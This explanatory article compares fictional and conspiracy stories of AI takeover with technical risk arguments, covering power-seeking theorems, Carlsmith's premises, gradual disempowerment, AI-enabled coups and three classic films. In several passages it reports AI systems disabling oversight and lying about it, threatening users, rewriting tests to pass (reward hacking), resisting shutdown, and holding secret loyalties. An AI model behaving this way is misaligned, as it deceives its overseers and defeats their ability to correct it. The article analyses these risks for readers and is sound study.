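# Fictional and conspiracy narratives of AI takeover: why they spread and how they differ from technical risk arguments

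## What counts as an AI takeover story

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over society. None has happened, but accounts of one have circulated for decades, first in novels, films and religious pamphlets and lately in posts written by chatbots. In many of them, a machine takes control while the public suspects nothing, or a few insiders know and keep quiet.

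Researchers who warn of catastrophe from AI use some of the same words, and their worry is also old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing. Some experts find it implausible that AI systems would ever escape human control, while others think even human extinction is possible. Those who warn of catastrophe make a technical risk argument, which states premises about how people build, train and use AI systems, so a critic can dispute each premise separately. For example, anyone can check the premise "Companies will connect AI systems to power grids" by finding out whether companies are doing it, but there is no similar way to check "The machines are waiting for their moment."

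### Five kinds of account

Accounts of AI takeover differ in what their tellers claim is true and in how much of it an audience can check. Works presented as fiction, such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network turns on humanity, do not claim to be true.

A rumour is passed on as fact, but nobody can trace it to anyone who was in a position to know. *The Beast Computer in Brussels* (Panchenko, 2017) describes how American Christian writers on prophecy in the late 1970s repeated a rumour that a giant computer in Brussels would take over the world's banking system. The story soon circulated without their names.

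A leak narrative takes its authority from a supposed insider, document or recording that the audience cannot check. The story that robots killed scientists in a Japanese laboratory, for example, has only one witness, an unnamed insider. Some leaks turn out to be genuine, but a listener cannot tell which until somebody produces the document or the witness.

Some takeover stories retell a real test or event as a revolt. Anyone can read the source, but the retelling has changed it. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told AI models to achieve a given goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Safety researchers have reason to care about this result, but a retelling that omits the instruction and the simulation makes it a story about a machine that rebelled against its makers.

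The remaining kind is the scenario, a detailed account of one possible future that forecasters write to make a forecast concrete. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, reads like a story but claims only that events could go roughly that way.

Accounts can change category as they spread. George Orwell's novel *1984* is presented as fiction and has no religious content, yet Panchenko notes that many Christian conservatives in the 1970s took it as a sign of the end times, and some as a precise description of the near future. A scenario can likewise be taken as a prediction if the people who repeat it leave out words like "could" and "perhaps". Judging a story therefore involves looking at the particular version as well as who first told it.

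### Conspiracy theories, true and false

Rumours and leak narratives often contain a conspiracy theory, though they need not. Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in such theories at Southern Methodist University, defines the term in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms* (November 2026). By his definition, a conspiracy theory blames an event or situation on powerful people or groups who secretly plotted to do harm. Mark Fenster's older definition, which Panchenko quotes, is the belief that a "secret, omnipotent individual or group" runs all or part of politics and society from behind the scenes. This is narrower because it describes lasting, hidden rule, while Dow's definition also covers a single cover-up.

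Both definitions fit two kinds of AI story. In some, people are the plotters and AI is their instrument. Dow gives the example of a belief that companies are building AI to destroy jobs, so that citizens come to depend on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. In others, the AI itself is the secret ruler. In the winter of 2025, the British magazine New Humanist published a guide to internet conspiracy theories that included the belief that a "Skynet-like entity" (Skynet is the computer network in the *Terminator* films) already controls the internet and, through it, everyone who uses it.

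None of this makes a conspiracy theory false by definition. Dow says that organisations do coordinate in secret, hide damaging information and mislead the public. The philosopher Charles Pigden goes further in *Popper Revisited*. He defines a conspiracy neutrally, as a group's secret plan to influence events partly by covert action, and finds history full of them. Every coup requires one, and some coups succeed. Examples of conspiracies include Watergate, the Communist old guard's failed attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the plots that brought William III to the English throne in 1688.

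Pigden objects to the use of "conspiracy theory" as a rebuttal. During the court case over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer, a lawyer suggested to the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, that the government had quietly let a friendly author publish an earlier book of secrets. Armstrong answered that this was "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and quite untrue. Pigden thinks the arrangement probably existed. He argues that a sound dismissal has to find a specific fault, such as that the alleged plotters did not know each other or lacked the means to carry out the plan.

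Dow instead faults what believers do with a theory once they hold it. They may hold it partly because it meets a need for certainty, security or belonging. It is reasonable to worry about job losses and to suspect that AI companies withhold information. The reasoning goes wrong when believers refuse to consider any explanation other than a plot, and when they treat contrary evidence as further proof of it.

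The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, stretches the label to cover artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine that surpasses people at everything. He calls that idea a dream "unmoored from reality" and sees parallels with conspiracy thinking. There may well be parallels in how people come to believe in it, but the label doesn't fit Dow's definition well, because companies that hope to build such a machine announce the aim publicly. However unrealistic the aim might be, it is not a secret plot.

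### Popper's objection

Conspiracy theories, as Panchenko describes them, assume that somebody intended whatever happens. Karl Popper attacked this assumption in the 1940s as "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that one explains a war, a shortage or a wave of unemployment by finding the people who wanted and planned it. Popper accepted that people conspire. But he objected, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that few conspiracies ultimately succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. He thought social science should explain the consequences that nobody foresaw.

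The "Dead Internet Theory", which dates from about 2021, illustrates the objection. It holds that bots now produce the vast majority of online activity, and its more extreme versions add a purpose, such as controlling the population. New Humanist confirms that bots occupy a significant share of the internet. After Elon Musk offered verified users of the social network X a share of advertising revenue, opportunists connected language models to paid accounts to attract attention, and bots began replying to bots. This is the theory's factual core, the part of the story supported by evidence. The bot activity seems to have grown because many people each wanted some advertising money, which didn't require anyone to plan a dead internet.

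Pigden replies that Popper refuted a view that nobody holds. Hardly anyone believes that plotters cause every social event and that their plans always succeed, and a plan that eventually fails can still have large effects. Pigden's example is George II, who delayed announcing his prime minister when he came to the throne. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a larger income than any previous king. Someone close to the king, probably the queen, may have planned the delay. The king may also have simply been indecisive, or he may have been indecisive at first and then prolonged the delay on the advice of someone who saw the advantage. Popper's general point doesn't establish which explanation is right, and Pigden says that only more evidence could, such as a letter or another courtier's testimony.

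Pigden is right that the frequent failure of plans doesn't show whether a particular one existed. But part of Popper's objection still holds. Anyone who alleges a plot should be able to explain how it got past the things that usually wreck plans. A company's release of a harmful AI product can be explained in the same three ways as the king's delay: design, drift, or drift that somebody exploited. Design is harder to establish than usual in this case because developers only partly control what they make.

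### How developers make an AI system

A current AI system begins as a neural network, a very large set of numerical units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples (mostly text, for a language model) through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. After weeks or months, the model has broad knowledge but is not yet specialised for any particular task. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model produces answers and receives a score for them, either from people who judge which answer is better or from an automatic check, for instance on whether a mathematical result is correct. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, developers add software that gives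 the model tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a command line. No one writes out by hand what the system will do in each situation, and Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

This is why the phrase "it was programmed to" is misleading. It implies that a person chose the behaviour and is to blame for it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It did this because its training had never distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching that spot, not because a programmer had told it to ignore coins.

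"It decided to" misleads in the other direction, because it suggests a will that formed independently of the training and then turned against the people in charge. The agent in the game had not turned against anyone. The phrase fits some newer systems better, because they write out reasoning before they act and choose between courses of action in the ordinary sense. But their choices still depend on their training, their instructions and the tools people gave them, and a story that mentions only the decision leaves these out.

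Some terms of art are easier to define with this picture in mind:

- Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. An early version of one leading chatbot sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", which nobody had intended.
- Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. A system whose job is to make a piece of software pass its tests could do it by rewriting the tests.
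- An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools. Manus, a commercial one, searches the web, writes software and makes online purchases.
- Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals make the same means useful. A system that designs medicines and a system that trades shares would both get further with more computing power, and neither would get anywhere after someone switched it off.
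- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A program that had copied itself to computers its developers could not reach would be a small case. It would not be a takeover unless it also held decisive power over society.

### Four questions for any takeover story

A story traced to a named author's published text gives a reader far more to check than one traced to a friend of an unnamed engineer. Finding the earliest version also shows what later tellers added.

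The factual core of the rumour about the computer in Brussels was the barcode, which was just reaching American shops when the rumour appeared. A true detail like this makes the rest of a story easier to believe, but it is not evidence for the rest.

Many AI takeover stories don't explain how the AI gets power. The machine becomes self-aware in one scene and commands the missiles in the next. In practice, somebody has to connect the system to the missiles or the banks, or the system has to break in, and an investigator can look for signs of either. Anyone making a technical risk argument has to say which of these they expect and why.

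AI takeover stories differ in what evidence could count against them. A film can be tested only on the picture of AI that viewers take away from it. A rumour can be very easy to test. One version of the Brussels computer rumour put the machine on three floors of a particular office building, and a visitor could have gone and looked. But if the story is that a hidden AI runs the internet and erases every trace of doing so, no inspection could count against it, and for the same reason none could count in its favour.

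## How researchers say AI could fail or gain power

Researchers describe several ways AI could gain power over people. An AI system could pursue a goal its developers never intended and gather power to reach it. People could hand work and decisions to AI a little at a time until they had lost most of their influence. Or a small group could use AI to seize a government, which is the only one of these cases that requires human plotters. Only the first case requires an AI system that works against everyone, including its developers.

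### What "loss of control" means

Governments and safety researchers often call such outcomes "loss of control", but they don't agree on how much the term covers. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on a fuller wording from the same report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), that covers any risk that arises when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

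*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of "loss of control" in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. Yet a California law now lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must report. A headline about a company that "lost control" of a model could therefore refer to a fault that engineers fixed the same day or to something close to a takeover.

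Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their stricter sense, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. This makes their judgment about existing systems somewhat less reassuring, because developers rely on tests to find out what a model can do before they release it.

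People can also lose control of AI without any malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system and cases in which AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

The argument about power-seeking AI begins with two common faults in training. One is reward hacking, which happens because developers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the argument as a whole, but his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives examples of this fault. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another experiment, researchers wanted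 a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and they rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was when it let go. The system stood the red brick on its end and let it fall.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward if more than one goal earns that reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent that kept running to the coin's old position is one example. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it learned to pursue keys for their own sake. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

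An agent with a bucket over its head does little harm, but researchers worry that the same faults could persist in systems capable enough to do serious harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

Developers might not notice such a goal in advance, because it is still hard to work out a network's goals from its weights. A system with a goal its developers would remove also has a reason to behave well during testing.

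### Why many goals could lead to power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with a wrong goal could have a reason to seek power even if the goal has nothing to do with power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the means that researchers expect to be this widely useful, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals from being changed, and acquiring resources and information. He points out that most of these are forms of power. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

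Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019, suspect that the whole worry about AI takeover comes from treating machines as if they were people. Turner, Smith and colleagues replied in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) with a mathematical argument that does not depend on machines having human-like instincts.

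In a toy example, an agent can end up in any one of four states. If it shuts down, it ends up in the first. If it stays on, it can choose among the other three. Nobody knows what the agent values, so each state is given a random value, with every state equally likely to be the best. Staying on is then the right choice with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 states instead of three, the probability would be 99/100. The agent has no fear of death in this calculation, and staying on is usually better only because it gives the agent more states to choose from.

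The result holds even if nobody draws the values at random. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The highest value lands on the shutdown state in 6 of them and on one of the other states in 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. When shutdown is a dead end and the agent could otherwise settle in several different states, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best to avoid shutdown. The researchers illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Even with arbitrary rewards in place of the game's scoring, the best strategy would usually involve escaping the ghosts, because a player who is still alive can reach thousands of other situations.

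Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems describe agents that always choose the best available action and can see everything relevant about their surroundings, while real systems rarely do either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents choose perfectly. They found a similar tendency across a range of ways of making decisions, provided that the decision-maker can be redirected towards different goals.

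A more basic limit is that trained systems don't get their goals at random. Developers choose the rewards and usually try to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy case, a developer who rewards an agent for shutting down on request is aiming for the 6 orders out of 24 that put shutdown first. The theorem shows that this target is small, but not how often developers miss it, which depends on how training works in practice.

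### Carlsmith's six premises

Even if most goals give an AI reason to seek power, several more steps have to happen before a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out these steps as six premises and estimates the probability that each will come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones do. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and represent the world well enough to work out what more power would do for them.

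| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
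| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith did not treat this figure as precise. When he used low and high estimates instead, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that very specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and that most of the people he talks to about the subject already worry about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

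Carlsmith expects a completely safe system to be hard to build, because developers using current methods search for a system that scores well and do not directly control what it pursues. But he thinks that training strongly against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning before one that costs $1 trillion. He also notes that $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

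The numbers are guesses, but readers can replace them with their own. A reader who is certain that companies will build these systems can set the first two premises to 100%, which raises the product to about 10%. A reader who puts the chance of power-seeking that causes trillion-dollar damage at 5% instead of 65% gets about 0.4%.

Some critics distrust any argument with so many steps, because the failure of a single one would prevent the catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who survey and reject objections to AI risk in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That doesn't answer the objection, since present harms don't make all six premises true. Carlsmith gives a better answer. He points out that people may be reluctant to assign very high probabilities to anything, so adding steps to an argument can lower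 the final number for no good reason. AI systems could also take power without all six premises holding. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. On his account, multiplying the premises' probabilities therefore gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking.

### The case against power-seeking

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals, but disputes that an agent will therefore take power regardless of the harm it causes. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support a catastrophe, the argument has to show that a wide range of AI agents would care so little about everything else that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power, and Thorstad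 finds no good argument for that.

Thorstad doesn't think the training faults supply one. The bucket and keys examples involved very simple systems, and he wrote in June 2026 that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree the argument needs. Modern language models are trained on enough text to interpret instructions as people mean them. When he asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

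The refusal shows that the model can recognise the mistake in Russell's example. It's weaker evidence of what a system would do over a long task with tools, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. The best evidence would come from watching systems carry out such tasks.

Thorstad also objects to Turner's theorem, and the toy case can illustrate the objection. Suppose shutting down led to nine harmless states instead of one, with the agent counting a different flock of sheep in each. Only three of the twelve end states would then require staying on. By the same reasoning as before, staying on would be best with probability 1/4, so most agents should choose to count sheep. If adding such states would work, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But it might fail because a sensible agent would regard all nine flocks as much the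 same, in which case counting states doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do. Thorstad concludes that, in either case, the theorem gives little support to fears of catastrophe.

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He agrees that "agents seek power" often predicts very little, because in many situations nobody can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. A laboratory might be more useful for one goal and an army for another. But the idea becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it get almost any outcome it preferred. The theory therefore works best in the most dangerous case. Tarsney still doesn't endorse the whole argument, and he thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to eliminate from AI agents.

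Two other sceptics appear in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey. The AI researcher Andrew Ng considers the future too uncertain for such concerns to be meaningful. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could end humanity, so that people can learn from the small failures. Shah's point is a good reason for optimism about faults people can see, but Carlsmith worries about hidden ones. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because an open attempt to gain power wasn't yet worth the risk.

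Thorstad makes a strong case against the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to dominate humanity. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power in a harmful way and that people fail to stop them, which could happen even if most systems were as harmless as Thorstad expects. Carlsmith still needs evidence that some systems would seek power this way, and theorems about random goals can't provide it.

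### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental progress in AI, combined with ordinary trends and incentives, could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible chain of events. AI becomes capable enough for companies to use it widely. It displaces people from paid work, and eventually many of them can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy.

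Each decision can be sensible for the person who makes it. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and its competitors then have to do the same or charge more. A ministry that lets AI draft its regulations gets them sooner. Governments and companies currently need people as workers and taxpayers, which gives people some leverage over them. If the work and the tax revenue came mostly from AI, people would have less to withhold. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it might be difficult to reverse by the time it was obvious.

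This explanation resembles the conspiracy theory that companies are building AI to destroy jobs, but it doesn't assume that anyone planned the outcome. It is the sort of explanation that Popper wanted from social science. If nobody is plotting, there is no plot to expose, and Kulveit and colleagues instead call for regulation, international coordination and more research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. A long pause in that progress would give institutions time to adapt. Michael Littman, a computer scientist whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, argues that superhuman machine intelligence would require changes in the social and physical fabric of society, and that "changes like that take time". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that even a slow transition might last only ten or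 twenty years, which is not long for every part of society to adjust.

The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment by early 2026, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses. These findings concern the displacement of workers, an early link in the chain, and are little evidence about the later ones. A country whose workers lose their jobs could still prevent destitution by taxing the companies that replaced them and supporting everybody on the proceeds. Wage figures alone can't settle the harder question of whether people would keep their political influence once the state no longer depended on their work.

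### AI-enabled coups

The remaining argument does involve human conspirators. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk.

The argument begins with the need for cooperation, which normally protects societies from coups. As the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Any of these people can refuse an order or warn somebody, which is one common reason plots fail. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle.

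Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists three developments that would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace human staff with an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. A general who planned a coup would no longer have to persuade any officers.
- An AI system could have a secret loyalty. It would appear to serve its users while advancing the interests of whoever had built the loyalty in. If an army bought such a system, it might not discover the problem until the system acted on it.
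- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They could use these to increase their power step by step until a coup was within reach.

A secretly loyal system would do exactly what somebody intended, but that person would have hidden the intention from everyone else. A misaligned system, by contrast, would seek power for its own goals. Because of the risk of secret loyalty, asking who controls a system, and who can check, is as important as asking whether it works properly.

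The argument's main weakness is that it depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Anyone who expects such AI to be decades away will not see this kind of coup as an urgent danger. The plotters would also need some human help as long as engineers had to train the AI to be loyal to them and officials had to connect it to weapons or government records. If several rival groups had equally capable AI, the others would resist if one tried to seize power.

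Davidson and colleagues would probably welcome this last point, since many of their proposals aim to create that resistance. They want AI projects to share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, set rules against misuse and audit systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to oversee the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. An investigator could use these proposals to look for specific problems, such as an audit that never took place or a military that depends on a single supplier. But knowing who could stage a coup is not evidence that any of them is planning one.

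A human coup could also end in an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong noted that a successful coup would be evidence that the AI was well aligned with its users, because it would have seized a country and handed it over to them. But the plotters would have to trust the AI before they had this evidence, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it in the meantime. If the AI turned out to have its own goals, they would already have given it the means to pursue them.

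## Colossus, WarGames and The Terminator

AI takeovers in films also begin when people give a machine power that nobody can take back. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984), the American military gives a computer control of nuclear weapons and then loses control of the computer. Each film contains an argument about how a machine takes power, but the reason it turns on people differs from film to film.

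| | *Colossus* | *WarGames* | *The Terminator* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the machine authority | The US president, who wants a perfect defence | Military engineers, after missile crews refuse to launch in a drill | The military, which connects it to the whole defence network |
| What it pursues | Preventing war, as its makers intended | Winning a game | The extermination of humanity |
| When it turns | Soon after activation, when people cut its link to a Soviet computer | When a teenager starts a game that it can't tell from a war | When it becomes intelligent |
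| How people resist | Sabotage and secret disarmament, which both fail | They wait for proof of an attack, then get the machine to learn that nobody can win | Guerrilla war and time travel |

### A machine that keeps the peace

*Colossus* comes closest to the technical argument. The film is based on a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, in which Dr Charles Forbin designs a computer to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor so that no enemy can disable it, which means its makers can't disable it either.

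Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. When the two governments grow nervous and cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. Colossus intercepts the one heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys an oil field and a town in Siberia. Colossus later merges with Guardian, has rebellious programmers shot, and announces to the world that it has prevented war and will now rule.

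This is the same mistake as in Russell's cancer example. Forbin's team asked for an end to war and left out everything else they cared about, such as freedom. The film also illustrates instrumental convergence. Colossus protects its connection and its missiles, and it plans a larger computer complex on Crete that would displace the island's 500,000 inhabitants. These steps help it prevent war and don't require it to hate people. Colossus also hides what it knows. It appears not to notice while the two governments secretly replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, then detonates two missiles as punishment.

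The film is less convincing about how Colossus gets into this position. The president gives it full control on its first day, with no trial period and no way to switch it off. The film assumes several steps that Carlsmith counted separately. The computer's abilities also grow almost at once, and Forbin's only explanation is that it may be "built better than we thought".

The film also has a conspiracy, but the conspirators are human. After the missile strikes, the Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. For a while, only a few insiders know that a computer is holding both countries hostage.

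### A machine that plays a game

*WarGames* begins with a drill in which many missile officers, who think the order is real, refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, conclude that people can't be relied on to launch and replace the officers with a computer called WOPR. According to the argument about AI-enabled coups, refusals like these normally protect a country from a coup. The engineers remove that protection because they want a reliable deterrent, not because they want to seize power.

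WOPR spends its time simulating wars and learning from them. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for new computer games, dials into it by accident and starts a game of "Global Thermonuclear War", playing the Soviet side. He disconnects, but the computer keeps playing. It fills NORAD's screens with bombers and submarines that don't exist, and the generals prepare to retaliate.

WOPR's behavior in WarGames is a failure of specification, not a revolt. Its makers gave it the aim of winning but never built in the difference between a simulated war and a real one. The agent that ran to the coin's old position had a similar fault. By the broader definitions, the people at NORAD lose control of WOPR for a few hours, but this is not an AI takeover because WOPR never tries to rule anyone.

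The most realistic part of the film may be how people prevent the first disaster. They delay retaliation until the bases that WOPR has listed as targets can confirm whether anything has hit them. A few months after the film opened, Soviet early-warning equipment falsely indicated an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was free to doubt the warning and judged it a false alarm. The incident did not involve artificial intelligence.

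The ending is much less realistic. WOPR tries to find the launch codes, and nobody dares to unplug it because doing so would automatically launch the missiles. David and the computer's designer make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It applies the lesson to nuclear war and stops. A real system with a badly specified goal might learn that noughts and crosses ends in a draw without applying that lesson to nuclear war.

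### A machine that wakes up

*The Terminator* spends only a few lines on the takeover. A soldier from the future explains that the military connected a new defence computer, Skynet, to everything and relied on it. Skynet became intelligent, judged all people a threat, and decided almost instantly to exterminate them. When the survivors fight back, it sends a robot to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

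The first step is plausible, because armed forces do connect computers to weapons. But the sudden awakening and the hatred don't match any of the routes researchers describe. Skynet's survival serves no further purpose, unlike that of Russell's coffee robot. The film also doesn't explain how a system for defending a country acquired the goal of killing everyone in it.

The 1991 sequel gives Skynet a motive. Its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, so it starts a nuclear war to stop them. This is closer to the technical argument about shutdown, but the conflict still begins with self-awareness, which plays no part in Turner's theorem. Someone using *The Terminator* as a guide would watch for a machine to become self-aware, and could miss a system pursuing a badly chosen goal without self-awareness.

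### Hostile and indifferent machines

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) uses Skynet as an example of a malevolent machine. He says that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, reject this picture because it attributes human emotions to machines. In those accounts, the danger is that the machine would be indifferent to people. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without wanting to exterminate it, and a motorway builder destroys an anthill without hating ants. Eden's main example, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers give it the overriding goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

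Eden also describes a machine that means well but does not understand what people value. It might conclude that keeping everyone on hallucinogenic drugs would be best for humanity. Colossus fits this description, since it offers people peace and plenty if they obey it.

The distinction between hostility and indifference affects what developers should look for. They might notice a machine's hostility, but an indifferent machine could be polite and useful until its goal conflicted with what people needed, so making it more polite would not make it safer.

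The claim that AI systems will be indifferent still needs an argument, though. The sea mink example shows that intelligent beings can be this careless, but not that AI systems will be, so Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking argument applies here too. Eden's confidence that machines won't develop human traits also looks weaker than it did in 2016, because language models now learn from human writing, including stories about hostile machines. An AI system with no malice of its own could also carry out a malicious owner's orders.

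Eden's complaint about the films is easier to accept. He says that critics often attack a film's plot when they mean to attack a scientific hypothesis, and that some attribute such plots to researchers who have rejected them. The press encourages the confusion by illustrating articles about AI with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face from *The Terminator*. *Colossus* might have been a better illustration, but few people saw it. It earned about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper Variety tracked, on a budget of $2 million, while *WarGames* earned about $125 million worldwide.

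### Reagan's question

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the first weekend of June 1983, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote the cyber war history *Dark Territory* and spoke to Knowledge at Wharton. The next Wednesday, at a White House meeting on another subject, Reagan described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, this led to the first presidential directive on computer security.

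Others have made a larger claim. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* playfully thanks the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. It dates the question to 8 June.

Government documents support part of Kaplan's story. An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a CIA cover sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the addition of computers significantly changed the policy's scope. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question.

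Neither the draft nor its cover sheet mentions *WarGames*, although the timing fits and the film had made Reagan ask about computers. The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually called NSDD-145, doesn't mention the film either. NSDD-145 cites foreign governments, terrorists and criminals who could intercept messages or break into computers, and it continues programmes that began under the 1977 directive. Reagan signed it on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he saw the film, not the ten months Kaplan gave in the interview.

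Officials had other reasons to act during those months. Later in 1983, young hackers broke into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In April 1984 a House subcommittee issued a report on computer security, which the GAO, Congress's audit office, cited when it testified about NSDD-145. Reagan's question probably drew attention to the problem and may have sped up the new policy. But if officials already planned to revise the 1977 directive, they might have added computers even if he hadn't asked.

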